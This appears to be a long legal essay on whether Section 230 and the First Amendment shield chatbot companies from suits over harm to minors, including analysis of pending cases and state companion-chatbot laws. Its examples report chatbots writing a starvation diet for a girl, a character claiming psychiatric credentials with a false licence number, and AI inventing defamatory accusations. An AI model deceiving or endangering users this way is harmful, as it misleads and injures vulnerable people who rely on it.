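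Free speech groups object to *Garcia*'s brief treatment of the First Amendment. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and points out that courts have for decades barred similar claims about other media. The criticism has some force, because the judge should have explained the distinction between an app and its ideas more fully. It is much less persuasive against a claim about age checks, which a company can add without removing anything from conversations. Other defences based on speech and platform immunity raise wider questions.

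Some critics worry about the number of lawsuits. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, correctly predicted that the ruling would encourage more of them. It suggested that early victories might give claimants false hope, or that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Neither has happened so far. OpenAI faces dozens of private suits and remains in business, while the *Garcia* defendants settled. Requiring claimants to prove a defect also protects careful companies, at least where the court expects the claimant to identify a practical, safer design.

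Even if everyone accepts that a chatbot is a product, the hardest objections remain, and they concern injury and causation. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a New York federal case in which the judge dismissed claims about addiction to online gambling because the state's law requires a physical injury for product liability. A claim on behalf of a boy like Sam, who has lost sleep and friends, might fail there for the same reason.

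When a child dies by suicide, the company can argue that many things contribute to a suicide and that it could not have foreseen the death. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports a similar argument about a shooting at Florida State University, where OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The argument is weaker when a child has described his distress to the chatbot for months, because the company's software processed every message. A jury would still have to decide whether a safer chatbot would have prevented his death.

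## Section 230 and the First Amendment: whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

In an American court, a family's claim against a chatbot company reaches a jury only if the company's legal defences fail. Two defences depend on who, if anyone, is speaking when a chatbot answers a child. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online companies from liability for information that someone else provided. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and an order to pay damages for speech can count as a restriction.

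### The test for Section 230 immunity

Congress wrote Section 230 mainly for websites that host other people's posts. Under its key sentence, which the magazine Reason quotes in full, nobody may treat such a company as "the publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". Courts generally divide this into three conditions. A company is immune if:

- it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which covers almost any website or app;
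- the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information;
- another information content provider supplied that information.

An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, a definition that Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) applies to AI-written advertising. Several people can be responsible for the same content, so a company that helped to develop it cannot claim that it is entirely someone else's. In a 2008 case about the website Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. An editor does this by deleting the word "not" from "he did not steal the painting", but not by correcting the spelling in a libel.

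A court can decide a case on the second condition without asking who wrote the content. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence and let the state sue the company over Instagram's design, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* explains. A claim that a chatbot lacked an age check could survive a Section 230 defence in the same way.

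### An answer, a summary and a character

Suppose a 13-year-old girl asks a standalone chatbot how to lose weight and it writes a plan for living on 400 calories a day. The meals and the calorie limit came from the company's model rather than from her, so the company is at least partly responsible for creating the plan, and the third condition fails. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that the company behind a chatbot would not have immunity, according to Reason. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in 2023 that the section might not cover generative output, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*.

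There are two arguments for immunity. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that some courts excuse a company whose algorithm is "content neutral" and bases its output on what the user typed. But those cases involved algorithms that sort or match users' posts without altering them. A company might also argue that its model only remixes other people's text. Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot*, by a lawyer who represents a claimant against Google, replies that this cannot explain a falsehood that existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it. The article also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before, which means that under the remix theory hardly any author would be the creator of a book.

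A summary of a web page is a closer case. If a search assistant copies a dangerous diet from a website word for word, another provider supplied the content. If it paraphrases the diet faithfully, the model generated the wording but arguably added nothing to the danger. But if the page says the diet is only for hospital patients under supervision and the summary leaves that out, the omission resembles the deleted "not", and the company should lose its immunity.

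A pending case in Minnesota could test this. Customers of the solar contractor Wolf River Electric were cancelling contracts, and some said they had read online about a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. There was no such lawsuit. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company sued Google for defamation in March 2025, alleging that Google's AI had invented the story. In a similar dispute under German law, according to Techdirt, the Regional Court of Munich held that Google's AI summaries were Google's own content, partly because they drew connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

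Responsibility for a user-written character is divided between the user and the company. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in May 2026 over "Emilie", a user-created character with more than 45,000 interactions by mid-April. According to the law firm Dechert, the state alleges that Emilie offered psychiatric assessments, claimed seven years of practice, and gave a false licence number when asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania. If the user's public description called Emilie a psychiatrist, the company has a good claim to immunity for displaying that description. Its claim is much weaker for the licence number, assuming that the model generated it during the conversation and the user didn't supply it.

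### Rulings on generative output

By October 2025 no court had decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, according to Peart and colleagues. The closest ruling since then came in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about advertisements. Investors who had lost money in a stock fraud alleged that the fraudsters used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which takes an advertiser's message and generates new text and images to promote it. On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool needed the fraudsters' ideas, but wrote that the resulting language "is still the creation of Meta".

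On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the claimants alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent advertisements written by others. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, compares the decisions and infers that newly generated material may fall outside Section 230. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from Crowell & Moring, notes that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) a judge of the same court held that a website does not lose its immunity by using generative AI to moderate posts. That earlier ruling fits the same pattern, because moderation software decides what happens to users' words and does not write any.

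The reasoning in *Bouck* applies more strongly to a companion chatbot than to the advertising tool, because a lonely child contributes less to a reply than a fraudster does to an advertisement. But *Bouck* is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and the investors who brought the case gained little from it. In June the judge dismissed their case because a federal statute bars such state-law claims when they concern false statements about securities. The investors could hardly deny that they were suing over false statements by Meta, because they had successfully argued that the statements were Meta's. That statute would not apply to a family suing over a child's death.

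Judge Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that only software had reviewed the advertisements, because Meta had chosen to use the software. A post on Goldman's blog describes this as a superficial answer to the question of when a machine "knows" something. The same question arises under COPPA when a child tells a chatbot her age and no employee reads the message.

AI companies have so far been cautious about claiming immunity for chatbots. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in *Garcia*, and an expert quoted in Fortune (2025) called this a sign that it is "probably not a valid defense". In *Starbuck v. Google*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots falsely told users he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge's opinion, lists Google's three arguments for dismissal, none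 of which is Section 230. Google argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damage, publication to others, or the required knowledge or recklessness about falsity. It assumed, for its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. The judge let the case continue in July 2026 but left the novel questions for later (Claims Journal, 2026).

A company's silence is weak evidence of what the law is, because the company may be saving the argument for a better case. An appeals court could also take years to answer the question. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a trial court's decision to deny it Section 230 immunity (Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). A chatbot company denied immunity would ordinarily have to finish the case before appealing, whereas a family could appeal at once if the court dismissed its whole case. Cope (2026),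 in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects that services of every size will have to fight expensive lawsuits over what their users say. That objection carries less weight when the company's own model, rather than a user, wrote the words.

Congress could settle the matter. Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023 would have excluded generative AI from the section's protection, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. A later bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue the developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

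### The argument that output is protected speech

If Section 230 is a poor fit, companies have more reason to rely on the First Amendment. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects words and pictures in every medium, including new ones.
2. A chatbot's output consists of words and pictures.
3. Someone with free speech rights has a stake in the output: the company that shaped the model, the user who prompted it, or the people who receive it.
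4. A statute or damages award that penalises the output restricts those rights.
5. The government must therefore justify the restriction under the tests that apply to speech.

In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) accepts the conclusion as a reading of current doctrine but regrets it. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the circulation of information to protecting editorial control, and that the First Amendment may end up blocking laws that protect children from manipulative systems.

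The first premise is sound but has exceptions. The First Amendment does not protect fraud or obscenity, and it gives only limited protection to defamation. Emilie's licence number might count as fraud. A starvation diet fits none of these exceptions well, since it may be neither false nor obscene.

The second premise is incomplete, because words are not always speech. If waves washed the letters "eat less" onto a beach, nobody would have said anything. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a model's output was expression. A chatbot's reply is much less accidental than the letters on the beach, but it might also lack a person who means something by it.

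Each of the three candidates in the third premise has a different weakness. The company can compare itself to an editor because it chooses the training text, rewards and written instructions. This comparison is convincing when the company has deliberately decided how the chatbot should treat a subject, such as by telling the model to discourage extreme diets. The argument is odd when the company says the reply was an error it tried to prevent, because it would then be claiming a message as its own while disowning it.

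Whether a user can claim a chatbot's answer as her own speech depends on who she is and what she uses the chatbot for. A novelist who directs a model through twenty drafts is using it much as she would use a typewriter. The user who wrote Emilie's description also expressed something in it. The girl who asked about losing weight did not express the 400-calorie plan, though she may still have a right to ask.

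That leaves the right to receive information, which doesn't require identifying a speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send the post office a written request before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, not those of the foreign authors. A chatbot company could argue that its users likewise have a right to read what a model writes, even if the model has no rights. The analogy is imperfect because the propaganda had human authors, but this seems the best of the three theories. It is weaker for children, who have narrower rights than adults to receive some material. It also gives little protection to a false licence number, because people have little interest in being deceived.

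The dispute over the fourth premise is about what a law or lawsuit targets. Boies Schiller Flexner expects that courts will have to separate claims about expressive output from claims about a model's design and missing safeguards. A rule that requires age checks does not penalise any particular sentence, but New York's ban on chatbots that offer minors "personal opinions" does.

### How hard a law is to defend

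Even if the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, the government may regulate it with a good enough reason. American courts apply three levels of scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, which normally applies when a law singles out speech for its content, the government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of achieving it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review, which applies to laws that do not restrict speech, requires little more than that the law be a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim.

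*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how demanding strict scrutiny is. The Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. It held that games are protected speech, that America has no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, and that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". California's studies showed a correlation between games and aggression but did not show that games caused it, and the effects were small.

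California had also argued that games are different because the player takes part. The Court replied that good books draw readers in too, and that children had long read stories in which they chose the plot. Chatbot companies will quote this passage. But a game of that period could not remember what a boy had said about his friends and use it to keep him at home. Justice Samuel Alito, who would have struck the law down only because it was vague, warned against assuming that new technology is the same as something familiar.

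By contrast, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required websites to check that visitors were adults if more than a third of the site's material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that the state may require proof of age because children have no right to such material, and that the burden on adults is incidental.

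The table predicts how courts might treat some of the chatbot rules in New York and California, assuming that they regard output as speech.

| Rule | Likely scrutiny | Main difficulty for the state |
|---|---|---|
| No sexually explicit role-play with minors | Intermediate for the age check, if the material is obscene for minors | Some milder romantic scenes may be protected |
| No promotion of disordered eating to minors | Strict | Proving that replies cause harm |
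| No personal opinions for minors | Strict | The rule covers harmless remarks about *Hamlet* |
| Notifications off by default | Intermediate or lower | Showing that the rule does not depend on the message |
| Age check before any companion features | Disputed | Many features are lawful for children to see |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Lenient | Little, if the notice is short and true |

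Courts disagree about laws that regulate platform features. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against platform designs and features that companies know can be harmful, finding that it prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) describes one of the laws still before the court in October as covering features that could "cause" suicide, drug purchases, eating disorders or addiction. In August 2026, by contrast, Judge Edward Davila declined to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds and timed notifications for minors without a parent's consent. Meta and other companies have appealed.

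Arkansas defined the forbidden features by their effects on users, whereas California named the mechanisms. A provider can tell whether its notifications are off, but it must guess whether a reply might cause an eating disorder. California's chatbot law also defines its defaults by mechanism. New York instead defines most of its "features" by what the chatbot says, which makes them look like content rules.

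Time limits raise their own First Amendment problem. Virginia limited under-16s to one hour a day on social media unless a parent agreed to more, which is stricter than California's two hours a day on a provider's chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge blocked Virginia's law in February 2026 because its exemptions for news, sports, entertainment and gaming sites made it depend on content. Chatbot laws that exempt customer service or video games are open to the same objection. A state could answer that it exempts those products because they do not simulate friendship, not because of their subject.

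Courts are also divided on age checks. A federal judge blocked Texas's age rules for app stores in December 2025 despite recognising that some children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025). The judge relied on *Brown*, as did another who blocked a Louisiana social media law (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Louisiana Social Media Parental Consent Law*). But CCIA, a technology trade association, concedes several defeats in its *2025 State Landscape Online Safety* (2025), including an appeal ruling that let Florida enforce its age checks during litigation. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio in a case over a law restricting minors' use of social media. Mike Masnick complains in Techdirt that courts are extending *Paxton* far beyond pornography.

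*Paxton* supports an age check for explicit role-play with a chatbot far better than it supports one for a cheerful companion that remembers a user's birthday. Under strict scrutiny, a challenger would also argue that parental controls restrict less speech. Ambrose already favours such controls, as a matter of policy, over checking every user's age.

Compulsory notices raise the reverse problem, because they make a company say something. States can fairly easily require businesses to disclose facts that nobody seriously disputes, such as that a chatbot is software. Health warnings are more open to legal challenge. A federal judge blocked Colorado's social media warnings for minors in November 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025), and a year later the trade association NetChoice sued New York over state-written warnings on websites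 (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). California's required warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors falls between fact and opinion.

### Challenges to laws on AI and children's design

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a state companion chatbot law violates the First Amendment. The known challenges to AI laws concern other subjects. In July, xAI asked a court to block Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images, arguing that the ban punishes "innocuous and protected speech" (MLex's *xAI seeks preliminary injunction against enforcement of Minnesota ban on 'nudification'* (2026)). The company had already challenged, partly on free speech grounds, a California law that makes AI developers disclose information about their training data (Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026)). The Minnesota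 case is more relevant to chatbots because it could require a court to decide whether generating an image is expression.

California's age-appropriate design code, passed in 2022 and modelled partly on the UK Children's Code, is a better guide to the risks for the state's chatbot law. Under the code, online services that children are likely to use must limit how they use children's data and assess the risks of their designs. NetChoice sued on First Amendment grounds, and federal judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the law before it took effect. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the block on the risk assessments, because they made companies give opinions on whether children might encounter harmful content and then reduce that risk. It sent the rest of the case back to Freeman. She then blocked the law a second time (Roth, in *California’s online child safety law blocked by judge*), and California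 appealed.

The British code has applied since 2021 without any comparable obstacle. California faces one because assessing harmful content requires a company to judge speech, and the state cannot easily compel that judgement. The risk assessments in its new chatbot law can be challenged on the same ground where they cover psychological harm from what a chatbot writes. They are more likely to survive where they cover physical harm, discrimination or intrusions on privacy. The state can also argue that a chatbot's provider is testing its own product, whereas the design code required websites to judge other people's articles and videos. That argument works only if a court doubts that the product's replies are the company's speech.

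### Claiming the words and disowning them

Companies are tempted to describe the same material in two ways. When Meta, TikTok and Google challenged California's law on personalised feeds, they called it a restriction on speech (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025)). When Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn a verdict that it had harmed a young woman's mental health, it claimed Section 230 immunity, saying she was addicted to other people's content (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

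For a social network, the two positions are not quite contradictory. An anthology's editor expresses something by choosing poems that other people wrote. But the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that a platform's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them, according to the Mass Law Blog. Judge Davila took nearly the opposite view in the California case, comparing a feed to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". On that view, a feed is not the platform's speech, which ought to strengthen the platform's claim to immunity.

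A company cannot claim that it merely selected and arranged other people's work when its own model wrote the chatbot's answer. If the company calls the answer its own expression, it admits that it was at least partly responsible for creating it, and partial responsibility is enough to lose Section 230's protection. American procedure lets a defendant argue inconsistent defences in the alternative, but a judge may take the inconsistency into account. A company can avoid the inconsistency by relying on its users' First Amendment right to receive the answer, as Character Technologies did.

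Claimants must argue the reverse, that the company created the answer but did not speak. They can defend both claims, because a company can be responsible for making something without expressing anything by it, as a toymaker is for a bear with a loose eye. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) accordingly warns companies that features which generate new content may lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection.

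The two defences are most consistent with each other on character apps, where the company can say under both that the character is a user's speech. If a stranger writes a description of a character who urges children to eat less, and the app displays it unchanged, the description is the stranger's speech, hosted by the company. A girl who reads only the description might have no claim against the company. If she starts a conversation and the character tells her to eat 400 calories a day, her lawyer will need to establish how much of that advice came from the stranger's description and how much from the company's model.
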